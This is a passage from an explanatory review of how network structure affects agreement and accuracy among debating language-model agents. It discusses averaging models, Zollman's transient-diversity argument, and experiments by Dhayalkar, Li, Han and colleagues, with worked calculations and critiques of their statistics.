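In 150 further runs, a large majority of each group started on one side of the Bitcoin or veganism debate. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards support instead. In the averaging model, by contrast, a group that starts mostly in favour ends mostly in favour, whatever the topic. Yazici and colleagues suggest that the agents' biases on these topics come from pretraining and later alignment training,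 but they did not test this.

Other tests of speed are smaller or use a different task. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared a chain, a star and a mesh using the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues, which should be bigger in networks that agree faster. The chain was slowest, as predicted, and did not reduce disagreement. But the star agreed faster than the mesh despite having a smaller gap. The star's hub was a judge that combined the other agents' answers, and the spectral gap does not capture that step because it is calculated from the links. In the naming game, Passaro and colleagues found that denser networks agreed faster in three of four models.

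### Updates that are not averages

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested the averaging rule itself on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Each opinion was a credence, the model's stated probability that a claim is true. Dhayalkar calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible two-digit answer, to avoid the randomness of sampled text.

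In each exchange, the chat history showed the model giving a percentage estimate. The next message reported another participant's estimate and asked the model for an updated one. Each of the two initial estimates took one of seven values from 5% to 95%. There were 45 claims (15 true, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain) and four phrasings of the peer's message. Including control runs that only asked the model to reconsider, there were 9,135 exchanges per model and 73,080 across all models.

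If an agent starts at x, reads a peer at p and moves to x′, the weight it has in effect given the peer is

w = (x′ − x) / (p − x).

An agent at 50% that reads a peer at 80% and moves to 65% has given the peer a weight w of 0.5. Under averaging, w must lie between 0 and 1, but it is above 1 if the agent moves to 85% and negative if the agent moves down to 45%. No choice of weights in W can produce the move to 45%.

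Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of all updates landed outside the range between the two opinions. These figures overstate the peer's effect. In one exchange in seven, both opinions were the same number, so any change fell outside the range. Models also drift when nobody contradicts them, as Hao and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Counting only updates that go against this drift lowers the share to between 4% and 38%. When the two opinions were at least 30 points apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the peer.

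### Where the group ends up

Dhayalkar then placed groups of 12 real agents in a fully connected network, a ring, a star or a small-world network for eight rounds, with 80 groups per model. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. When Dhayalkar replayed the same encounters with pure averaging, the gap never widened. A single outlier can widen the gap while most of the group draws together, so these results are consistent with the steady decline that Yazici and colleagues measured.

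Changing the network moved final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The Llama groups ended with an average credence of 0.14 in the false claims, and the Gemma-3 4B groups with 0.79. The small groups discussed only four of the 45 claims. The two false ones were that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains.

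To simulate larger groups, Dhayalkar replaced the real agents with a function fitted to each model's measured exchanges. Dhayalkar ran each function in 1,620 simulations, each with 10,000 agents and 30 rounds, on 27 random networks of three types. Groups based on four of the eight models mostly came to believe the false claims. Model size was not decisive, since the 7B Qwen model was among the four and the 3B Qwen model was not. The wording of messages also affected the 3B model's groups, which, with the same networks and starting opinions, ended at an average credence of 0.30 when peers sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

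Neither the average degree nor the algebraic connectivity, a related eigenvalue that measures how well connected a network is, explained any of the variation in the final average on its own. Dhayalkar concludes from this that the network hardly matters and that consensus theory fails for language models. The first conclusion is too broad, because the study measured the final average but not how fast groups reached it. The lack of an effect doesn't count against the theory either, because large groups of perfect averagers with random starting opinions also end near their starting average on any connected network where no agent has more than a tiny share of the links. In random networks of 10,000 agents, even the hubs normally have only a tiny share.

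The theory is wrong that the starting average determines the final one. With the two smallest Qwen models, groups ended at the same average whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. Each exchange shifted opinions slightly in one direction, and over 30 rounds these shifts outweighed the starting views. Both studies' results contradict the theory on this point, so this is the best-supported departure from the averaging model.

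The evidence that the network does not affect which opinion the agents settle on is narrower. In both the small groups and the simulations, each agent read only one neighbour's opinion per round, however many neighbours it had. The study therefore could not detect an effect of seeing several peers at once, such as pressure from a visible majority. The opinions were single numbers, and the agents exchanged no arguments. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, whose token probabilities are often not fully available.

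### Agents that never move

Some of the simulations included committed agents, which the software reset to a credence of 0.95 after every round. In the averaging model, even one such agent eventually pulls a connected group to its position if nobody else is committed. In the simulations, making 10% of the agents committed moved the final average by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. The share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for the 3B Qwen model, from 100% to zero for Llama, and from 91.4% to 70.4% for the 7B Qwen model.

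Part of this drop may come from the way Dhayalkar defined consensus, as a final standard deviation below 0.12. Suppose the other 90% of agents agree perfectly on a value m. If the calculation includes the committed agents, the standard deviation is

√(0.1 × 0.9) × (0.95 − m) = 0.3 × (0.95 − m).

This is above 0.12 whenever m is below 0.55. A group would then not count as agreeing even if every agent except the committed ones rejected a false claim. This effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama groups ended high on true claims and still lost consensus in every run. But the figures do not show how much the ordinary agents disagreed with one another.

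### When the network changes the outcome

Agents in these experiments could always return to an earlier opinion. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would share a political post that they could not later withdraw. All 1,000 agents ran on the 7B Mistral model, and a few chosen at random shared the post at the start. The researchers told each agent how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and the agent then decided whether to share it. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared the post. The process ended when a round produced no new sharers.

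The network strongly affected how far a post spread. The table gives the share of agents that must start with the post for it to reach half the population. Baumann and Starnini calculated these values from the measured responses of single agents, and the full simulations came close to the calculated curves in most cases.

| Post | Sparse random network (2 links on average) | Denser random network (5 links) | Network with hubs (about 6 links) |
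|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | more than 30% | 21% | 13% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

One reason is that each new sharer gives an agent another chance to join in. If f(m, k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when m of them have done so, its probability of having shared by the time m contacts have is

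F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

With a probability of 20% at each of three exposures, the total is already 49%.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The gun post spread most easily on the sparse network because agents with few contacts shared it after seeing very few of them do so. An agent with three contacts shared it 82% of the time after one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

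These results support the two earlier studies' finding that content matters, but they limit the claim that topology does not determine the final outcome. That claim has support when agents can keep revising their opinions. When decisions are final, a decision can stop spreading partway through the network, and where it stops depends on which agents see which others. A debate that ends at the first unanimous answer is similar in that no agent can change its mind afterwards.

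The study covers one small model and four posts, and its agents had no memory of earlier decisions and were prompted to act as users trying to maximise engagement, but the measurement problem it found is more general. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent, and the predictions failed badly. Posts spread everywhere from the smallest start if agents were assumed to respond to the fraction of their contacts who had shared the post, and hardly spread at all if they were assumed to respond to the number. Dhayalkar's measurements, in which an agent reads one peer, may be equally poor at predicting a debate in which it reads five.

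## When slower agreement produces better answers

In the averaging model, a ring and a fully connected group end at the same opinion, and the ring only takes longer to get there. Delay gains nothing by itself. It can help only if the agents learn something while they still disagree. The argument for sparse links comes from research on scientists and other human groups, and it has four premises:

1. A good alternative can look bad at first, so a group needs time to test it.
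2. In a densely linked group, everyone sees the same discouraging early results and may drop the alternative at once.
3. In a sparse group, some members do not see those results and go on testing.
4. Once enough evidence has built up, the rest of the group adopts the better option.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave an influential version of this argument in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He later coined the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough for a group to test its alternatives and then disappears. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* uses transient diversity to explain the benefits of several quite different arrangements, including sparse networks, noisy communication and members who are slow to change their behaviour.

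### Four researchers and a new treatment

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers choose between working on an established treatment and a new one. Everyone knows how often the established treatment works, so only trials of the new one provide information. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only C and D test the new one.

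The new treatment is better, but by chance both trials point slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who learns of one such result multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The last column of the table applies Zollman's numbers to a case he did not work out, a ring in which C and D are opposite each other and so do not read each other's results.

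| Researcher | Belief before the trials | After, if all four share results | After, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone shares results, all four agents end below 0.5, so none of them tests the new treatment again. In the ring, agent D stays above 0.5 and runs another trial. The chance of two unlucky trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

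The sparse network can give the better treatment a second chance, but D may still give up, because one more unfavourable result would take D below 0.5 too. B joins in only if D's later trials produce three more favourable results than unfavourable ones. If those trials are as informative as the first, this happens about 42% of the time. If C and D are neighbours in the ring, D reads C's result and all four give up at once.

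### Rings, wheels and complete networks

The full model comes from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Option A succeeds half the time, and every agent knows this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and the agents do not know which. In each round, every agent picks the option it thinks is better, tries it n times, and updates its belief on its own results and those of its neighbours. If someone's n trials of B produce s successes, each agent that sees them calculates

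new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

The exponent is positive when more than half of the trials succeed. A run ends in failure when every agent chooses A, because the agents then get no more evidence about B. It ends in success when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that B is better.

Zollman made B the better option, gave the agents random starting beliefs and ran each network 10,000 times. He compared a ring, a fully connected network and a wheel, which is a ring with one agent linked to everyone. The ring settled on B most often, followed by the wheel and then the fully connected network. The ring was also the slowest, and the fully connected network was the fastest.

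He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than any other common network measure, and denser networks did worse. Clustering also lowered the success rate somewhat. Inequality in the number of links per agent made no difference, so the wheel probably does poorly because of its extra links, not its hub. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks had every possible link or were missing at most three.

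To see why, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-agent network with runs of the most reliable six-agent network. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many agents switched options in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no agents testing it in the next round. Its agents had pooled so much of the same evidence that their beliefs were closer to 0.5, where one bad batch of results could make them switch.

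All this applies only when the unfamiliar option is better. If A is better, every network eventually settles on A, and the links affect only how long that takes.

### How hard the question has to be

Early evidence is often not misleading, in which case a group has no reason to wait. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model across a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. Zollman had used a success rate of 0.501 for option B. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and zero from 0.525 upwards.

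These thresholds follow from the binomial distribution. At a success rate of 0.501, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials contain fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against B. The share falls to about 25% at 0.51 and about 5% at 0.525, where even agents in the complete network rarely see enough of these batches to abandon B.

The ring's advantage grew with smaller batches and shrank in larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rate, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in 100% of runs but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

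Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring doing worse in this model, so a weaker form of Zollman's result still holds. Sparse links help small groups that collect little data on nearly equal options. Language-model debates usually involve small groups, but they typically last only two to five rounds. Even the complete network of 100 needed far more rounds than that, and it collected new data in every round.

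Sparse links are also an odd remedy when good data are scarce, because they reduce the data that each agent receives. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest keeping the links and changing the agents, for instance by making them more stubborn or more willing to explore, or by requiring more evidence before the group accepts or rejects a theory.

### Other ways to keep an alternative alive

Zollman himself had shown in 2010 that stubbornness can do the same work as sparse links. In that version of the model, an agent's starting belief about an option resembles a record of α past successes and β past failures. Its estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n trials it becomes

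(α + s) / (α + β + n).

Suppose an agent sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials. If α and β are both 2, its estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If both are 3,000, it falls only to 0.497, and the agent is much more likely to go on testing.

The ring again did best when agents started with weak beliefs, but the order reversed as Zollman made those beliefs stronger. Stubborn agents in a complete network kept testing both options and then had enough shared evidence to agree. Stubborn agents in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which he counted as failure. Either sparse links or stubborn agents can preserve an alternative, but combining them may make the disagreement permanent.

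Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory, and little work on it followed until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers and received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman argues that the theory might have recovered sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if some had been harder to convince. Both together would have been just as bad, because the field might then still be arguing.

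Dense networks can do better than sparse ones when agents explore enough. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight agents usually take the option with the better record but try the other one a fixed share of the time. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it, agents earned more in a ring than in a complete network if they explored 5% of the time, but less if they explored 35% of the time. Both differences shrank as the options became easier to tell apart.

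The source of bad evidence also matters. Holman and Bruner (2015) added biased agents that try to win the group over to their view. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the more connected networks then did better. A sparse network that protects a group from unlucky results may therefore leave it more exposed to biased agents.

### Searching among many solutions

Most problems offer more than two options. In a 2007 simulation, David Lazer and Allan Friedman represented the possible solutions as points on a landscape, with better solutions higher up. A rugged landscape has many peaks of different heights. An agent that improves its solution by small steps will climb the nearest peak and stop, even if a higher one exists elsewhere. Suppose a solution consists of three switches, and having all three off scores 0.6. Flipping any single switch lowers the score, but flipping all three raises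 it to 1. An agent that flips one switch at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6.

Lazer and Friedman's agents could also copy their best-performing contact. In a fully connected network, the best early solution spread to everyone, so the group did well at first, but then all the agents were improving the same solution. A lattice, in which agents had links only to their nearest neighbours, improved more slowly but ended with better solutions because different parts of the network were still improving different ones.

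Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that this result depends on how agents copy. They simulated 100 agents whose solutions were strings of 15 binary digits, with 32,768 possibilities. In the simple version of the task, each digit contributed to the payoff independently and there was one peak. In the complex version, a digit's contribution also depended on other digits, which created many local peaks. The researchers tested ten different networks, running each combination for 200 steps and repeating it 1,000 times. In nine of the networks every agent had 19 links, and the tenth was fully connected.

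At each step, an agent looked at the solutions of a few randomly chosen contacts, usually three. Under one rule it considered the solution with the highest payoff, and under the other it considered the most common one. Under either rule, it switched only if that solution had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise, it changed one digit of its own solution and kept the change if the payoff rose.

Barkoczi and Galesic measured each network's diameter, the number of links between its two most distant members. Networks with larger diameters ended with higher payoffs when agents copied the best performer (r = 0.83), but with lower payoffs when agents copied the majority (r = −0.77). These correlations come from ten networks, several of which have the same diameter, so their direction is more informative than their exact size.

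When agents copy the best performer, a solution starts to spread as soon as one agent finds it, and long paths in the network slow the spread. Copying the majority is already slow, because an agent that samples three different solutions finds no most common one and has to search for itself. Using this rule in a network with long paths keeps good solutions from spreading. Copying the majority still gave a higher final payoff than copying the best performer in every network.

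Two further results qualify the idea that a group should disagree for a while and then unite. In the complex version, sampling three contacts worked better than sampling nine on the same network, under both rules, so the number of peers an agent reads at once can matter separately from the number it is linked to. In a fully connected network, the groups that copied the majority did not settle on a single solution, and they did better than the groups that agreed completely. In the simple version, which has only one peak, all the rules eventually led to the best solution and differed only in speed.

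### Experiments with people

Simulated agents follow whatever copying rule the researcher gives them. For *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Mason and Watts ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. The experiments used eight networks, and each person saw the choices of three others. Groups did better in efficient networks, which spread information quickly, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. People in these networks also explored more, so fast communication did not simply cause early copying.

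Barkoczi and Galesic think the participants were following something like the majority rule. Participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared. This would explain the result, but Barkoczi and Galesic inferred the rule from published data and could not observe what participants were doing.

In other experiments, slower communication led to better results. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, held 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own. Groups in inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. This result fits the simulations, because participants who take up any visible improvement behave more like agents that copy the best performer than like agents that follow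 a majority.

In an experiment on how groups accumulate innovations, Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partially connected groups produced more complex innovations than fully connected ones. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied when people had contact instead of who was linked to whom. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities, and members saw one another's routes always, intermittently or never, depending on the group. The groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as those with none, and their average route was about as good as in groups with constant contact. A designer who wants to slow agreement can therefore keep all the links and use them less often.

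People collaborate as well as copy. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents can copy a better solution or work with a contact to find one that neither could reach alone. The study compares a fully connected network with a line, which has the longest possible paths. The line did better when agents mostly copied, and the fully connected network did better when they mainly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same agents working alone.

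In a recent overview, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief. The evidence supports this conclusion, because sparse links have an advantage in some models and experiments, but that advantage disappears or reverses with modest changes to the task or to how agents learn.

### When delay helps

Taken together, the models and experiments suggest four conditions under which slower agreement is likely to improve the result:

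1. The problem is hard, in the sense that early evidence often misleads but more evidence would correct it.
2. The agents differ at the start, and at least one of them favours a good option or is in a position to find it.
3. The agents go on gathering evidence while they disagree.
4. The agents can recognise a better option when they see one.

A debate among copies of one model without tools can meet the first condition, but only for some kinds of error. On a hard question, extra time helps if the model makes random slips in arithmetic, because further attempts tend to expose them. If the model has learned a popular myth, further attempts will mostly repeat it, so extra time doesn't help.

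Agents usually differ little at the start. Copies of a model that receive the same prompt differ only through random sampling, so they often make the same mistakes. Even in Zollman's model, where starting beliefs are independent, three agents have a one in eight chance of all starting with confidence below 0.5 in the better option. If that happens, none of them tries it, and the group can't correct the mistake however its members are linked. With ten agents the chance falls to about one in a thousand, but adding copies that make the same mistakes would reduce it much more slowly.

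Zollman's model differs most clearly from language-model systems in how agents gather evidence. Researcher D holds out by running another trial, whose result can change others' minds, whereas a language-model agent that holds out usually just restates its answer. It may redo the calculation or find a better argument, which is a kind of new evidence on a mathematical problem. On a question of fact, it can consult only its own training and its peers' messages. Those messages also differ from the data that Zollman's agents exchange, because an agent that reads the same answer from three peers cannot easily tell whether they reached it independently or took it from one another. It may therefore count the same evidence several times.

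Recognising a better option is also much easier in the simulations. In Barkoczi and Galesic's model, agents see the exact payoff of a solution before they adopt it, so copying can never leave them worse off. Debating agents without tools see only answers and arguments, which they often misjudge. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents that read four peers, only one of them correct, were usually still wrong. A correct minority of such agents can survive for many rounds in a sparse network without convincing anyone.

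Tools can give agents new evidence before they agree. An agent that can run code or search documents has a reason to keep working on an unpopular answer, and a failed test gives its peers grounds to change their answers. Without tools, delay mainly protects the agents' first answers from the influence of other agents' answers. A majority vote taken before the agents read each other's answers provides complete protection and takes less computation.

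## Fixed sparse networks: measured accuracy, cost and speed

Several experiments have tested whether language-model agents do better with fewer links between them. The simplest design keeps the links fixed for the whole debate and varies only how many peers each agent reads. Sparse networks took longer to reach consensus in these experiments, but their final answers were better in some and worse in others.

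### Six agents at four densities

Li and colleagues ran the founding study. Six GPT-3.5 agents debated for five rounds, and each agent read five, four, three or two of the others. The main test used 100 algebra problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and a second used 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In a third, the agents chose the more harmless of two dialogues and were scored on how often they agreed with human raters. Developers can use such choices as labels to train other models. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling test with Mistral 7B on 500 examples.

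| Density | Peers read | MATH | GSM8K | Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | Harmlessness, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.3 |
| 4/5 | 4 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 0.8 | 62.2 ± 0.2 |
| 3/5 | 3 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 67.5 ± 1.0 | 60.4 ± 0.4 |
| 2/5 (ring) | 2 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 61.7 ± 0.2 |
| Vote without debate | 0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 |

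The ring used 41.5% fewer input tokens than the fully connected network on MATH, 43.6% fewer on GSM8K, and just over 50% fewer on the labelling tasks. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, the saving was 33.1%, because every prompt also contains the image. Excluding image tokens, the saving was 40.6%.

### What the error bars allow

Accuracy changes unevenly as links are removed. On MATH, it rises, falls and rises again. The best network has a density of 4/5 on MATH, 3/5 on GSM8K and 2/5 on harmlessness with GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues point out that at least one sparse network beat the full one on the labelling tasks, but they compared three sparse networks with one full network, so a sparse one would come first three times out of four even if all four were equally good.

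The comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because Li and colleagues gave all four networks the same first answers, so none began with an advantage by chance. They also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, for the text-only mathematics. Because the first answers were fixed, the error bars show how much the rest of the debate varies between runs, but not how much the result would change with other questions.

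With 100 questions, each question is worth one percentage point, so the ring's lead on MATH is two questions. Even if the two networks differed on only those two questions, both questions would favour the same network half the time by chance. For the 4/5 network's 3.5-point lead, the equivalent probability is about one in eight.

Li and colleagues also tested MathVista with GPT-4o, simple arithmetic with GPT-3.5, and helpfulness labels with both GPT-3.5 and Mistral, which makes eight accuracy comparisons in all. The ring was at least as accurate as the full network in all eight, and 0.9 points more accurate on average. But the 3/5 network was less accurate than the full one in six of the eight, and 0.8 points less accurate on average. If removing links improved accuracy, the 3/5 network should have beaten the full one too.

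So there is fair evidence that a ring of six agents is at least as accurate as a full network on these tasks, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate. A smaller test on GSM8K with four agents fits this reading. The ring scored 82.7% and the full network 81.7%, with overlapping error bars, and the ring used a quarter fewer input tokens.

### Two explanations for the ring's results

Li and colleagues offer two reasons why agents might do well with fewer peers. One is that wrong answers from peers mislead them. They define Q(n, p) as the probability that an agent answers correctly after reading n solutions, of which a share p are correct. To estimate it, they wrote prompts with two to five solutions and varied how many were correct.

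Reading more solutions made the agent more likely to be right when most of them were correct, and much less likely when most were wrong. In one transcript, an agent adopted its peers' wrong count of how often a doorbell rang. The test covered only three GSM8K questions, with 100 runs each.

This effect can favor either the dense or the sparse network. Suppose an agent adopts the majority answer among the peers it reads, and each peer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The agent is then right 78% of the time if it reads three peers and 84% if it reads five. If each peer is right only 30% of the time, the agent is right 22% of the time with three peers and 16% with five. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the agent averages 50% with either three or five peers. Wrong peer answers could therefore explain why dense networks might do worse on hard questions,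 but by the same reasoning dense networks should do better on easy ones. Li and colleagues did not split their main results by difficulty, so those results cannot show whether this happened.

Their other explanation is that agents in sparse networks take longer to reach consensus. They call the rounds before consensus "effective debate rounds", because agents very rarely changed their answers afterwards. Sparser networks tended to have more of these rounds on both the reasoning and the labelling tasks.

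This is good evidence that sparse links delay agreement, as the averaging model predicts. It is much weaker evidence that the delay improves answers, because Li and colleagues did not count how many mistakes the agents corrected in the extra rounds.

### Seven agents checking facts

In a later experiment, accuracy rose with the number of links. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. The claims dated from January to June 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each agent read between two and six of the others. A debate stopped when all seven agents agreed, or after ten rounds.

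With GPT-4o and a setting that made agents fairly self-reliant, accuracy was 0.79 in the ring and rose to 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85 as each agent gained more neighbours. The time to consensus fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4, so the groups that took longest to agree were also the least accurate.

The ring did not save tokens either. It used about 7,600 per claim, compared with 7,200 in the full network. Each round used roughly 1,500 tokens in the ring and 2,100 in the full network, but the ring needed 50% more rounds. Li and colleagues ran every debate for five rounds, so the savings they report don't account for any extra rounds a sparse network might need.

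The networks with three and five neighbours are not quite comparable with the others, because seven agents cannot each have an odd number of two-way links. Three each, for example, would require 7 × 3 / 2 = 10.5 links. Some links in these networks must therefore run one way, or some agents must have a different number of neighbours.

### How the pooling formula works

Han and colleagues added a calculation to the usual debate. Each agent i gives a verdict yᵢ, which is 0 for true and 1 for false, and a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then computes a score:

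sᵢ = (α pᵢ yᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ yⱼ) / (α pᵢ + (1 − α) Σⱼ pⱼ)

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and α is the self-weight. The agent's new verdict is "false" if the score is at least 0.5 and "true" otherwise. The increase from 0.79 to 0.85 given above is for α = 0.75.

Suppose an agent calls a claim false with a confidence of 0.8, and its neighbours all call it true with a confidence of 0.7. With two neighbours, the agent's score is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 and it keeps its verdict, but with six the score falls to 0.60 / 1.65 = 0.36 and it changes its verdict to true.

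The formula adds up the neighbours' confidence without dividing by the number of neighbours. If all agents are equally confident, an agent with α = 0.75 effectively gives itself 60% of the weight when it has two neighbours, but only 33% when it has six. Adding links therefore also reduces the weight each agent gives itself, and the main results cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

Dense networks also did better when Han and colleagues ran debates without the formula, in which agents reacted only to what they read. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 0.71 in the ring to 0.76 in the full network, and the time to consensus fell from 6.9 rounds to 5.0. Accuracy also rose by five points with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

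The formula also affected speed, with groups agreeing fastest at α = 1. At that setting it ignores the neighbours, so an agent's verdict changes only if the language model gives a different one after reading their reports. In the full network with GPT-4o, these groups took 2.9 rounds, while groups with α = 0 took 5.8. Lower self-reliance thus went with slower consensus in Han and colleagues' figures, although they write that it can speed consensus up. At α = 0, an agent replaces its own verdict with that of its neighbours, which in the averaging model can make agents keep swapping sides.

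### How certain the increase is

Each figure is an average of ten runs, and Han and colleagues state only that the standard errors are below 0.09. If an error were near that limit, a difference of 0.06 would be too small to distinguish from chance. The actual errors on accuracy are probably much smaller, since the choice of 448 claims contributes a standard error of only about 0.02 to each figure.

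The full network was more accurate and reached consensus faster than the ring in all 18 comparisons, which cover three models, each tested with five self-weights and without the formula. All 18 use the same claims, however, so the result could reflect a peculiarity of this dataset. The average times may also be too low, because the time to consensus is undefined for groups that still disagree after ten rounds.

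A single GPT-4o agent was right on 70% of the claims, so the plain debate in a ring, at 71%, hardly improved on it. Han and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a majority vote over the seven first answers. If the agents' mistakes were independent, such a vote would be right 87% of the time. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so the true accuracy is lower, but it could still be close to that of the best debates.

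A star did better than the ring with much less discussion. Six agents sent their verdicts to a hub, which decided in a single round. At α = 0.75, the hub was right 80% of the time with GPT-3.5, 82% with GPT-4o and 80% with Llama, compared with 75%, 79% and 78% for the ring. But the result depended heavily on the hub. A GPT-3.5 hub was right on only 77% of the claims when some of its peers ran on GPT-4o. It agreed with 81% of the verdicts from GPT-3.5 peers and 69% of those from GPT-4o peers, although the GPT-4o peers were more accurate.

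The choice of hub also mattered in the star network that Li and colleagues built from one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral agents. Accuracy on the harmlessness task was 67.0% with GPT-3.5 as the hub and 65.8% with a Mistral agent as the hub.

### Confident wrong cascades

Han and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's verdicts by correctness and confidence, and found more high-confidence errors in networks with more links and lower self-weight. They call it a "wrong-but-sure cascade" when a group converges on a wrong answer with high confidence. Average accuracy does not capture this drawback of dense networks.

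At α = 0.75, GPT-4o groups misjudged about 94 claims in the ring and 67 in the full network. Agents in a dense network can make fewer mistakes and still be more confident in the ones they make. Those mistakes are harder to catch for a reviewer who checks only the answers the agents were unsure about.

In one example, seven fully connected agents judged the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four agents correctly called it false, with confidences of 0.59 to 0.63. The other three called it true, with confidences of 0.55 to 0.58, arguing that a spider looking for shelter might head for a large object that happens to be a person. Two rounds of discussion made this argument seem more credible, and by round 3 all seven agents called the claim true, with confidences of 0.71 to 0.80.

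The correct agents were in the majority and more confident, so majority pressure does not explain this case. Applied to the opening reports, the pooling formula would leave all four of these agents with the correct verdict at any self-weight. The language models must have changed their verdicts after reading the argument. This is premature consensus, because the group found no new evidence but still dropped the correct objection that spiders generally avoid humans.

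Han and colleagues did not report a ring's result on the spider claim, so the example shows that such cascades happen in dense networks but doesn't show that the links caused this one. Confidence also rose when groups were right. In a ring that correctly judged a claim about germs and flushing toilets, confidence rose from 0.55–0.65 to 0.70–0.75 in three rounds. High confidence after a debate may therefore indicate little more than agreement among the agents.

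The theory in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* assumes that the social pressure on an agent is proportional to the number of peers it reads, which is one reason to expect more cascades in dense networks. In the paper's experiments with Llama 405B, a biased consensus could form within a few rounds.

### Tracing right and wrong answers

Accuracy alone does not show whether a network spreads mistakes or corrections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the two separately. They forced one agent to give a particular answer and checked whether the group's final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They kept everything else the same, so they attributed any change to that agent.

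For each agent i, the effect Cᵢ is 1 if the forced answer changes whether the group is right, and 0 if it does not. The score for a network of N agents is

T = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ / √dᵢ

where dᵢ is the agent's degree. Dividing by √dᵢ gives well-connected agents less weight, since they would be expected to have more influence anyway.

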